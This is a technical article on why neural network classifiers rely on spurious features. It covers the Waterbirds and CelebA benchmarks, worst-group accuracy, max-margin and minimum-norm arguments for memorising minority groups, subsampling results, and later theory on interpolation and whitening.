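# Margins, norms and spurious correlations in neural networks

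## Groups, margins and norms

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function correctly labels most or all of a set of examples. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average loss over those examples, where the loss is a number that grows as an output gets worse. A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the network will do well on every kind of example. Suppose some feature of the input goes with the label in 95 examples out of 100. A network can use that feature to fit the 95, fit the other five some other way, and reach a training error of zero. On new data, it will then tend to fail on examples like those five. Researchers call such a feature spurious, or a shortcut, and call a feature core if its relation to the label holds everywhere.

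One family of explanations for why networks rely on spurious features, even when a core feature is available, is based on margins and norms. The margin of an example is, roughly, how far it lies on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary. The norm is the overall size of the classifier's weights. Both quantities also appear in arguments for particular loss functions, weight penalties, and retraining or deleting parts of a network.

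### The benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a standard test case for this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or of land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the kind of bird: seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, everything else as landbirds. The background is the spurious attribute, and in the training set it matches the bird about 95% of the time. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list their sizes:

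| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are the minority groups. There are few of them, and their backgrounds suggest the wrong label. A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but misclassify every image in both minority groups. Average accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, and the usual metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) define its complement, worst-group error, as the maximum over groups g =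 (y, a) of the expected error on examples from g, where y is the label and a is the spurious attribute.

In the 2019 experiments a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 100% training accuracy in every Waterbirds group under ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%. On the worst group it was 60.0%, not far above a coin toss between two labels. The failure therefore arises between training and test, since the network had fitted all 56 waterbirds on land. (Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so small differences near the top of the scale deserve little weight.)

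Three other datasets recur. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or non-blond hair, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs combine a negation word with entailment. CivilComments consists of online comments labeled toxic or not. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, and the smallest group is 12,731 toxic comments that mention none.

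The four datasets pose different problems. On Waterbirds, the best guess depends on the background, since 98.4% of the training images with a land background show landbirds and 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. On CelebA, only 24.2% of the women are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for either gender, though knowing the gender changes the odds. CivilComments is similar, where 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Some of the difficulty on those two datasets probably comes simply from one label being rare, which a theory of misleading features does not need to explain.

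### Margin, normalised margin and the smallest norm

In a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, a network with weights θ produces an output f(θ; x) on an input x, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. The margin of an example is y·f(θ; x), which is positive when the prediction is right. With more than two classes, the margin is the score (logit) of the correct class minus the largest score among the others. The smallest margin over the training set is m(θ).

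The raw margin cannot be used to compare classifiers, because making the weights larger can raise it. For a linear classifier, doubling the weights doubles every margin and changes no prediction. Many networks behave similarly. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A linear classifier has L = 1. A network of ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero) has L equal to its number of layers if it has no bias terms, the constants that networks usually add at each layer. The normalised margin, m(θ)/‖θ‖^L, removes the effect of scale. Here ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a linear classifier, the normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The max-margin classifier is the one with the largest normalised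 margin.

Maximising the normalised margin turns out to be the same problem as finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give the argument for any homogeneous model, and it takes four steps:

1. Fix a direction u in weight space, of length 1, that classifies every training example correctly, so that m(u) > 0.
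2. Stretch it to length c. The smallest margin becomes c^L · m(u).
3. All margins are at least 1 exactly when c ≥ m(u)^(−1/L). The smallest norm that works in this direction is therefore m(u)^(−1/L).
4. That number falls as m(u) rises. The direction with the largest normalised margin is the direction that needs the smallest norm.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy dataset on which one can check this by hand. The positive examples nearest the boundary are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the nearest negative ones are their mirror images through the origin. The weights (0.5, 0.5) give all four points a margin of exactly 1, with a norm of about 0.71. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would also separate these points, but it would need the weights (2, 0), with a norm of 2, to bring its smallest margin up to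 1. The normalised margins of the two classifiers are 1.41 and 0.5.

In this form, each training image contributes one constraint, that its margin be at least 1. The constraint is the same whichever group the image belongs to, so a waterbird on land counts as much as a landbird on land. A model that is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every training example, can meet all 4,795 constraints in many ways. It might use the core feature for every image, or it might use the background for most images and memorise the rest. Memorising here means fitting an example through directions that are specific to it and don't help on new data. These options can be compared by the norm each one requires.

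### What gradient descent provably does

This matters for ERM only because ordinary training tends towards small norms or large margins, even though the average loss has no term for either. This tendency is a form of implicit bias, where a training algorithm ends at one particular solution among the many that fit the data. Soudry and colleagues characterised this bias exactly for linear classifiers.

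Their setting is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), on separable data, that is, data which some linear classifier gets entirely right. This loss gets ever closer to zero as the margins grow but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights without end. The norm diverges, and what remains to study is the direction. The theorem states that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

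where ŵ is the smallest-norm classifier whose margins are all at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Since log t grows without limit, the direction of w(t) converges to that of the max-margin classifier.

This happens because each example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its margin, roughly as e^(−margin). Early in training, the margins are small and every example has some pull. Later, when one example has a margin of 10 and another a margin of 20, the one with the smaller margin pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still contribute. A weight vector that combines only these examples, with non-negative coefficients, satisfies the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem. The limit does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size as long as it is small enough.

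Training approaches the max-margin direction slowly. After t steps, the loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t for almost every dataset (and like log log t / log t in degenerate cases). Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues took this as a reason to keep training long after the training error has reached zero. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, the validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while the validation loss more than doubled. Because convergence is so slow, a limit theorem may also describe a classifier that nobody trains long enough to reach. Hill and colleagues still found a gap between the trained classifier and the limit on real features after ten times the usual training.

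For deep networks the results are weaker. Lyu and Li assume a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as the logistic loss, and a training loss that at some moment drops low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. From then on, they prove, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. They also prove that any direction in which the weights settle is that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the smallest-norm problem. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum: the weight vector is a non-negative combination of the gradients of those margins that equal exactly 1, so no small change reduces the norm, to first order, without violating a constraint. For a linear classifier the problem is convex and every KKT point is the true optimum. For a deep network it need not be, and the paper's title claims more than its theorem. (The proof for ReLU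 networks also needs gradient flow, the idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.)

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found that how close gradient flow comes to maximizing the margin depends heavily on the architecture. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, it reaches the global optimum. For two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a dataset on which gradient flow from a random start has a positive probability of converging in direction to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. They also showed that the KKT point is a local optimum in two-layer networks without shared weights if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. This guarantee excludes convolutional networks, which share weights.

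The theorems apply even less directly to the networks in the benchmark experiments. ResNets are not homogeneous, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) listed them as a case that researchers did not yet understand well. The optimiser matters too. Hill and colleagues trained all their ERM networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Soudry and colleagues had shown that Adam did not approach the Euclidean max-margin direction on a toy dataset even after two million epochs. Later theory suggests that such methods favour a large margin in some other norm. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves a KKT result for steepest descent in which the norm that defines each step also defines the margin, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same framework to two optimisers in current use. Anyone who uses "the norm" of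 a trained network as an explanation therefore needs to specify which norm they mean and why they chose it.

The linear theorem applies most directly to the last layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the network is a linear classifier on the features they compute. Last-layer retraining, which freezes those features and fits a new linear output on held-out data, is logistic regression. Much of the theory about margins and groups therefore uses linear models, and applying it to the features themselves is an extrapolation.

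### Three roles of the norm

Arguments in this literature use the norm in three ways that are easy to run together, partly because the formula is often the same.

A generalisation bound caps a classifier's test error by its training error plus a term for how flexible the model class is. Norm-based capacity control measures that flexibility by the size of the weights rather than their number, so a smaller norm at a given margin gives a tighter cap. The bound does not describe how training arrives at the weights. It uses the norm as a measurement of the trained network, and a large norm only makes the cap looser.

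In this account, the norm acts as a tie-breaker among all the weights that fit every training example, and training ends at those with the smallest norm for margins of at least 1. According to Sagawa and colleagues (2020), the candidates differ in which features the model uses and which examples it memorises. The claim that training selects the smallest norm needs support from an implicit-bias theorem or from measurements of trained networks. It can also count against small norms, because if using the background and memorising 240 exceptions requires a smaller norm than the alternative, a preference for small norms produces the shortcut.

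An engineer can add a norm penalty, so that training minimises the loss plus λ‖θ‖², where the chosen strength λ sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the parameters small. For linear models, Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that the minimiser of this penalised loss approaches the max-margin direction as λ shrinks to zero. Soudry and colleagues point out that at any fixed λ above zero, the minimiser is generally not a max-margin solution.

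In their 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty strength λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. They also cut the learning rate a hundredfold to keep training stable, so the penalty was not the only change. Under ERM, the ResNet-50 then stopped fitting the minority images. Training accuracy on the worst group fell from 100% to 35.7%, and worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. With the same penalty and a loss based on the worst group instead of the average, worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%.

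## Why a minimum-norm classifier memorises small groups

A minimum-norm classifier uses the background as a shortcut only if memorising the birds on the wrong background adds less to the norm than memorising the birds that are hard to recognise. In a 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues proved a theorem that formalises this comparison for linear classifiers.

### The cost of memorising an example

Each input in the model has one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number N of noise features. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1. The core feature is drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and variance σ²_core, and the spurious feature from a Gaussian with mean a and variance σ²_spu. The noise features each have mean zero and variance σ²_noise/N, and carry no information about y or a. Of the n examples, n_maj are majority examples, where a = y, and n_min are minority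 examples, where a = −y.

The noise features make memorisation possible. When N is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length close to σ²_noise. Adding α times one example's noise vector to the weights changes the output on that example by about α·σ²_noise and hardly changes the output on any other example, including test examples. A classifier can therefore correct each training mistake separately. Changing an example's output by r in this way adds about r²/σ²_noise to the squared norm of the weights, and these increases add up across examples because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal.

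Proposition 1 of the paper gives the price of relying on the spurious feature. Put a constant weight γ₁ on it, large enough to bring every majority example to a margin of 1, and no weight on the core feature. Since σ²_spu is tiny, this works for all the majority examples at once. The same weight pushes each minority example the wrong way by at most a constant multiple of γ₁, so each one needs a correction of bounded size. The squared norm of the result is at most

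γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²_noise,

for constants γ₁ and γ₂. Only the number of minority examples appears in it.

Proposition 2 covers classifiers that put no weight on the spurious feature. The core feature is noisy enough that, with σ_core = 1, it has the wrong sign in 16% of all examples, and no positive weight on it can classify those examples correctly. These classifiers must therefore memorise a constant fraction of the training set, across both majority and minority groups, and each has a squared norm of at least γ₃·n/σ²_noise for another constant γ₃. When n_min is a small enough part of n, the spurious-feature classifier has the smaller norm.

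These two propositions compare extremes, and a real classifier can mix the features. The full proof of Theorem 1 deals with all of them. Its conditions are:

- The minority makes up at most one example in 2,001 and has at least 100 examples.
- σ²_core is at least 1.
- σ²_spu is at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)).
- σ²_noise is at most n_maj/600².

Then, for every sufficiently large N and with high probability over the training set, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. The paper contrasts this with a classifier that has no noise features (N = 0) and so cannot memorise. If the minority share is 1 in 2,001, σ²_core is 1, σ²_spu is 0 and the training set grows without limit, minimising a loss that weights every group equally gives this classifier a worst-group error below 1/4.

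These conditions are severe: they imply at least 200,000 majority examples, and the minority groups of Waterbirds make up 5% of its training set, a hundred times the share the theorem allows. The theorem establishes that the failure can happen, but we can't use its constants to predict when it will. A smaller example, simple enough to work out directly, shows the same effect under much milder conditions.

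### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are minority examples, the spurious feature equals a exactly, and the core feature has mean y and variance 1. The noise vectors are exactly orthogonal with squared length 10, so using them to correct the classifier's output on one example by r adds r²/10 to the squared norm of its weights.

A classifier with weight s on the spurious feature and none on the core feature gives majority examples a margin of s and minority examples a margin of −s, before any memorising. To reach a margin of 1, they need corrections of 1 − s and 1 + s. The squared norm is

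s² + 95(1 − s)² + 5(1 + s)²,

which is smallest at s ≈ 0.89, where it comes to 19.8. Almost 18 of that pays for the 50 minority examples.

With weight c on the core feature and none on the spurious one, an example has a margin of c(1 + z) before memorising, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The expected squared norm is

c² + 100·E[max(0, 1 − c(1 + z))²].

This reaches its minimum of about 47 at c ≈ 0.66. At that weight, roughly 70% of the examples still fall short of a margin of 1 and need some correction. Using the core feature instead gives a value more than twice as large, even though only that feature works in every group.

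The true minimum-norm classifier puts a weight of about 0.8 on the spurious feature and 0.42 on the core feature, and its squared norm is about 14.6. The memorised part of its weights has no effect on new examples, so its predictions there depend only on the two features. These predictions are wrong for about 0.2% of new majority examples and about 82% of new minority examples. With groups in their training proportions, the average error is about 4%, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses only the core feature, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would also choose the classifier that relies on the spurious feature.

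Discarding 900 majority examples leaves 50 of each kind. The squared norm of the spurious-only classifier becomes s² + 5(1 − s)² + 5(1 + s)², or 10 + 11s². This is smallest at s = 0, where the classifier ignores the spurious feature and memorises all 100 examples, each adding 0.1 for a total of 10. The squared norm of the core-only classifier drops to about 5, so it is now the smaller of the two. In this balanced set, the minimum-norm mixture puts no weight on the spurious feature, and the error is 16% in every group. With 1,000 examples, the spurious-only and core-only classifiers have the same norm when about 13% of the examples belong to the minority.

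### Model size and worst-group error

The memorisation argument suggests that a model too small to memorise should do better on minority groups than a large one, as long as the training loss gives those groups enough weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by varying model size under a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set.

On CelebA they trained a ResNet-10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they fed images through a fixed pretrained ResNet-18, passed the resulting features through between 1 and 10,000 random projections, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They also made a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points, 90% of them majority, with 100 core and 100 spurious dimensions. A core dimension had a hundred times the noise variance of a spurious one. Here they again used random projections and logistic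 regression. The results, as worst-group test error, were:

| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | ERM, across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The best small models didn't fit all their training data. On CelebA, the width-1 network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, and on Waterbirds, the best model, with 90 projections, misclassified 17.7%. The large models reached zero training error in every group and had better average test accuracy, but their test errors were concentrated in the smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

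In the last column, worst-group error under ERM was high at every model size. So these experiments show that large models lose the benefit of reweighting, not that a larger model trained with ERM is worse than a smaller one.

The synthetic data allowed a closer test of the explanation, because the experimenters could change one property at a time. Large models had the lowest worst-group error when the experimenters either replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero or made the groups equal in size. Making the spurious features noisier relative to the core features had a similar effect: small models beat large ones only when the ratio σ²_core/σ²_spu was at least about 1. The number of minority examples and the relative noise of the features are also the two quantities that determine the norms in the propositions. The evidence for photographs is less direct. Zero training error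 with high test error on the minority groups suggests memorisation, but experimenters cannot directly set the noise in a feature such as a bird's shape.

### Discarding majority examples

Removing majority examples lowers the norm a classifier needs to fit the training data using the core feature. The subsampling method proposed by Sagawa and colleagues keeps the whole of the smallest group, randomly draws the same number of examples from every other group, and trains on them with ERM. This discards most of the training data, keeping 224 images on Waterbirds (less than 5%) and 5,548 on CelebA (3.4%).

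It worked well all the same. On all three datasets, larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. A large network trained on the subsample of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained with reweighting on all the data had 25.6% and 11.3%. (Reweighting leaves every majority example in place, so a large model still has to bring them all to a margin of 1.)

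Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared such simple schemes with more elaborate methods on all four benchmarks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and the pretrained language model BERT for text. In the table below, group DRO is the loss based on the worst group. The first four columns give worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.7 points over five runs. The last column gives the change in this accuracy, averaged over the datasets, when they allowed neither early stopping nor a strong weight penalty.

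| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | −9.4 |
| Subsampled classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | −8.5 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | −12.0 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | −10.3 |

The last column fits the memorisation argument best. Only group subsampling still did well when training ran long with little to stop the network from fitting all the training data. Reweighting's best runs did nearly as well, but they stopped early. On CelebA, the chosen run had seen only about 44% of the majority examples when it stopped, so in effect it had subsampled them.

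Subsampling classes without regard to groups did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the random draw can leave out the few examples of the worst group. The norm argument suggests another reason. Balancing the classes of Waterbirds leaves 1,113 birds of each kind, but about 5% of each kind are still on the wrong background. The training set is therefore smaller, while the background remains as good a shortcut as before.

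The minimum-norm argument has to account for an exception, MultiNLI, where balancing the groups hardly helped but group DRO gained about 10 points over ERM. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so a classifier needs other features to fit most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that with such a mild shortcut, the loss from discarding data cancels the gain from breaking the correlation. Balancing the groups would leave only 9,126 pairs, about 4% of the training set.

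The ERM row's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% from the 2019 experiments, though both used a ResNet-50. In the later experiments, each method was run with 50 random settings, and the setting and stopping epoch were chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Choosing by average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ERM and 10.4 for subsampled groups, averaged over the datasets. A good part of the apparent difference between two training methods can therefore come from tuning.

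Group subsampling also needs a group label for every training example, which people seldom have. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a subset without group labels. They first train a model that gives extra weight to the examples it already fits well, so that it learns mostly the spurious feature. They then freeze it and train a second model with the first model's log-probabilities added to its outputs, so that the second learns what the first missed. The two models' accumulated losses give each example two difficulty scores, one for its spurious part and one for its core part, and an algorithm uses these scores to pick the subset. They report that ERM on a selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over a standard ERM model.

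This theory concerns the speed of learning, not the final norm, but group balance also matters in it. In a simplified model of a wide network, minority examples have negative expected margins early in training if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the majority's share of the data. At α = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the condition cannot hold, however strong the spurious feature is.

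### The tails of each group

Extra majority examples can also tilt a max-margin classifier's boundary when there is nothing to memorise. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found that whether this happens depends on the tails of the data, meaning how far a group's most extreme examples lie from its centre.

In this model, the group (y, a) is centred at yμ + aψ, where μ points along the core feature and ψ, at right angles to μ, points along the spurious one. Examples scatter around the centre equally in all directions. Each majority group has p examples and each minority group has m. X(n) is how far the most extreme of n examples typically lies from the centre in a given direction.

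Now let the classifier's weight vector have length 1 and make an angle φ with μ, tilted towards ψ. The smallest margins in the two kinds of group are approximately

majority: ‖μ‖ cos φ + ‖ψ‖ sin φ − X(p)

minority: ‖μ‖ cos φ − ‖ψ‖ sin φ − X(m).

At φ = 0 the classifier ignores the spurious feature. If X(p) is larger than X(m), the majority groups then have the smaller margin, because a larger sample has more extreme members. Tilting the classifier towards ψ raises the majority margin and lowers the minority margin, so the max-margin classifier tilts until the two are equal or until it reaches μ + ψ, the direction it would take if there were no minority examples.

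The theorems describe two limiting cases. If X(p) − X(m) is at least 2‖ψ‖ plus a small correction, the classifier converges to the direction μ + ψ, and with high probability subsampling gives a strictly lower worst-group error. If X(p) − X(m) becomes negligible next to ‖ψ‖, the classifier trained on all the data converges to μ in their two-dimensional model, and discarding data gains nothing. (In higher dimensions the second result needs some further conditions.)

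Gaussian data can fall under the first case. The largest of 3,498 draws from a standard Gaussian is typically about 3.6 and the largest of 56 is about 2.3, with the maximum growing roughly like √(2 log n). For a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the figures are 1.00 and 0.96. Both are close to the upper limit of 1, so sample size barely matters. When the classes differ in size but contain no groups, the same kind of asymmetry shifts the boundary towards the smaller class without rotating it.

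The tilt may be small, however. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian example, m = p^τ for some τ below 1. Their condition for the full tilt requires ‖ψ‖/‖μ‖, which equals the spurious weight divided by the core weight, to be below (1 − √τ)/√6. For the largest and smallest Waterbirds groups, p = 3,498 and m = 56, so the limit is 0.12. In the worked example above, the spurious weight was almost twice the core weight. Tails alone probably don't explain a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

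Their experiment used the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each dataset. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63% on Waterbirds and 36% on CelebA, and refitting the last layer on subsampled data raised these to 88% and 83%. They then reduced the 2,048 features to the four principal components that explain about 99% of the variance. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 66% and 40% with all the data and 89% and 83% with subsampled data. A linear classifier with four weights cannot single out 240 minority images, so memorisation in the last layer does not explain the gap. Memorisation in the earlier layers still might, since the network had been trained on those images when it produced the features. The histograms of the top features have tails, but that mainly rules out the uniform case.

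### Interpolation and invariance

Both arguments so far concern the classifier with the largest margin. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no rule that fits the training data avoids the problem, even one with no preference for small norms.

The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, with N₁ and N₂ examples and N in total. In an environment with coefficient θ, an example with label y has mean yμ_c + yθμ_s, plus Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The core direction μ_c has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the spurious direction μ_s has a correlation with the label that takes the sign of θ. The first environment has θ₁ = 1. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all θ between −1 and 1, so a classifier with low robust error must be nearly invariant, with almost no component along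 μ_s.

The theorem holds for any N₁ and N₂ above 65 and any required normalised margin γ up to 1/(4√N), where the margin is in units of roughly an input's length. If θ₂ is above −N₁γ/√(288·N₂), then there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three things are true, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage method that does not fit all the training data achieves a robust error below any target chosen in advance.
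2. The plain average of y·x over the training set separates the data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Any learning rule whose classifier separates the training data with margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

An invariant classifier that separates the data does exist in this setting, namely μ_c itself. The obstacle is finding it. The proof draws the directions μ_c and μ_s at random. In very high dimensions, any part of the weight vector outside the span of the training examples is then almost orthogonal to both and has no useful effect. What remains is a weighted sum of training examples. Bringing every example to a margin of γ, including each of the N₁ examples from the first environment, forces a certain total weight onto those examples, and that weight brings μ_s along with it. The classifier's component along μ_s, relative to its component along μ_c, is then at least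 about

(‖μ_s‖²·N₁γ) / (‖μ_c‖²·√N₂).

Once this ratio reaches 1, some θ between −1 and 0 cancels the core signal, and the error there is 1/2.

The theorem fixes the sample sizes and the margin first, then chooses signal strengths that make interpolation fail, so it does not show that interpolation fails at every signal strength. In general, the core signal must be sufficiently weaker than the spurious one. The two can be similar in strength, and θ₂ can take any value, when N₂ is at most N₁²γ²/288. With γ at most 1/(4√N), this means that fewer than one example in 4,600 comes from the second environment. As in the 2020 theorem, the constants require conditions far from those of any benchmark.

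The result also doesn't contradict the success of large models on subsampled data, because those models fit every remaining image without having to fit the discarded ones. For two environments of equal size, the theorem only covers θ₂ above about −0.01. Group-balanced Waterbirds is closer to θ₂ = −1, where the spurious relation fully reverses in half the data.

Wald and colleagues checked the prediction in simulations with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. They trained linear models with five methods designed for invariance or robustness, including group DRO. In low dimensions, these methods had a clearly lower robust error than ERM. As the dimension grew, all five fit the training data perfectly and their advantage faded. The two-stage method learned robust classifiers. It fits one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose a combination of the two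 that gives positive examples the same average score in both environments. The second stage sets only two weights, so the method cannot interpolate.

An experiment on Waterbirds added a penalty for missing waterbirds at different rates on the two backgrounds. With a single logistic regression, the penalty narrowed the gap only when the model had fewer than about 1,000 random features, roughly the number at which it began to fit all the training images. With a two-stage fit, the penalty narrowed the gap by about 20% on average at every size. This effect is modest and was not measured in worst-group accuracy, but the theory does predict that the penalty stops narrowing the gap for a single regression once the model fits all the training images.

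### Model size under ordinary training

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) is evidence against the view that large models are bad for minority groups. The researchers trained networks of varying depth and width with ERM and no group information, until average training accuracy was close to 100%. They used ResNets and BERT models, both pretrained and randomly initialised, and pretrained VGGs and MobileNets. Larger models did not have worse worst-group accuracy in any series. With pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made little difference on two CelebA tasks, or on any task without pretraining.

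This does not contradict the 2020 experiments, which found that larger models did worse under reweighting and that models of every size did poorly under ERM. When Pham and colleagues repeated the earlier set-up, with random projections of fixed features, they also found a worst-group error near 50% on Waterbirds for models with more than 1,000 features. Larger models did not solve the problem either. They list an ERM worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, less than half of what group DRO had reached in 2019. Still, the practical advice for anyone who lacks group labels is to use the larger pretrained model, which is the opposite of what the memorisation argument might suggest.

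The gains from pretraining are compatible with the norm argument, because adding parameters to a fixed set of features is different from replacing the features with better ones. In the worked example, relying on the core feature required a large norm because the feature had a variance of 1. If a better pretrained network supplied a core feature with a variance of 0.1, the core-only classifier would have a squared norm of just under 4, compared with about 20 for the spurious-only one, even with the same 1,000 examples and only 50 in the minority. This explanation is possible but not established, since Pham and colleagues left the effects of pretraining to future work and did not measure how noisy the core features were.

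More recent theory also points to an advantage of large models. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved that, under assumptions about the data and the model class, if a classifier fits n noisy training examples with only about n parameters, inputs must lie close to its decision boundary on average. Keeping this average distance large takes on the order of n·d parameters, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the distance grew with network width and correlated with test accuracy, while traditional norm-based measures were largely uninformative. These results concern test data from the same distribution as the training data and do not cover minority groups. But they mean that the squared norm, which determines the outcome in the linear examples above, may be a poor measure of how a small deep network differs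 from a large one.

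## Why features with large scale are preferred

In the memorisation model of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature was too noisy to classify every training example. In the benchmarks, it often seems less noisy. The bird in a Waterbirds photograph determines the label, apart from labelling errors, and hair colour determines it in CelebA. A classifier could in principle fit every example with the core feature alone, yet trained networks still use the background.

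One explanation is that the two features differ in scale. A feature with values ±10 needs a weight of 0.1 to produce a margin of 1, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm. A feature with values ±1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. If the two always agree in sign, their contributions to the minimum-norm classifier's margin are proportional to their squared scales, so about 99% of each margin comes from the larger feature.

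### The norm in whitened coordinates

Real inputs have many correlated features, so scale has to be measured along directions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general form for a linear classifier with weights w. First subtract the mean from the training inputs and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors u_k are directions at right angles to each other along which the data are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues λ_k are the variances along them. Now change coordinates:

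z_k = (u_k·x)/√λ_k and v_k = √λ_k (u_k·w).

Each z_k has variance 1, which is what "whitened" means. The classifier's output is unchanged, since the factors of √λ_k cancel and w·x = Σ v_k z_k. The norm, however, becomes

‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k.

Here v_k² is the variance that direction k contributes to the classifier's output, and the same contribution adds less to the norm when λ_k is large. The sum leaves out directions in which the training data do not vary, because weight there would raise the norm without changing any margin. The max-margin classifier minimises this sum subject to all margins being at least 1, so it can use high-variance directions even if others would separate the whitened data better. An explicit penalty on the squared weights adds the same sum to the loss, whatever the penalty's strength, so the effect does not depend on training to the max-margin limit.

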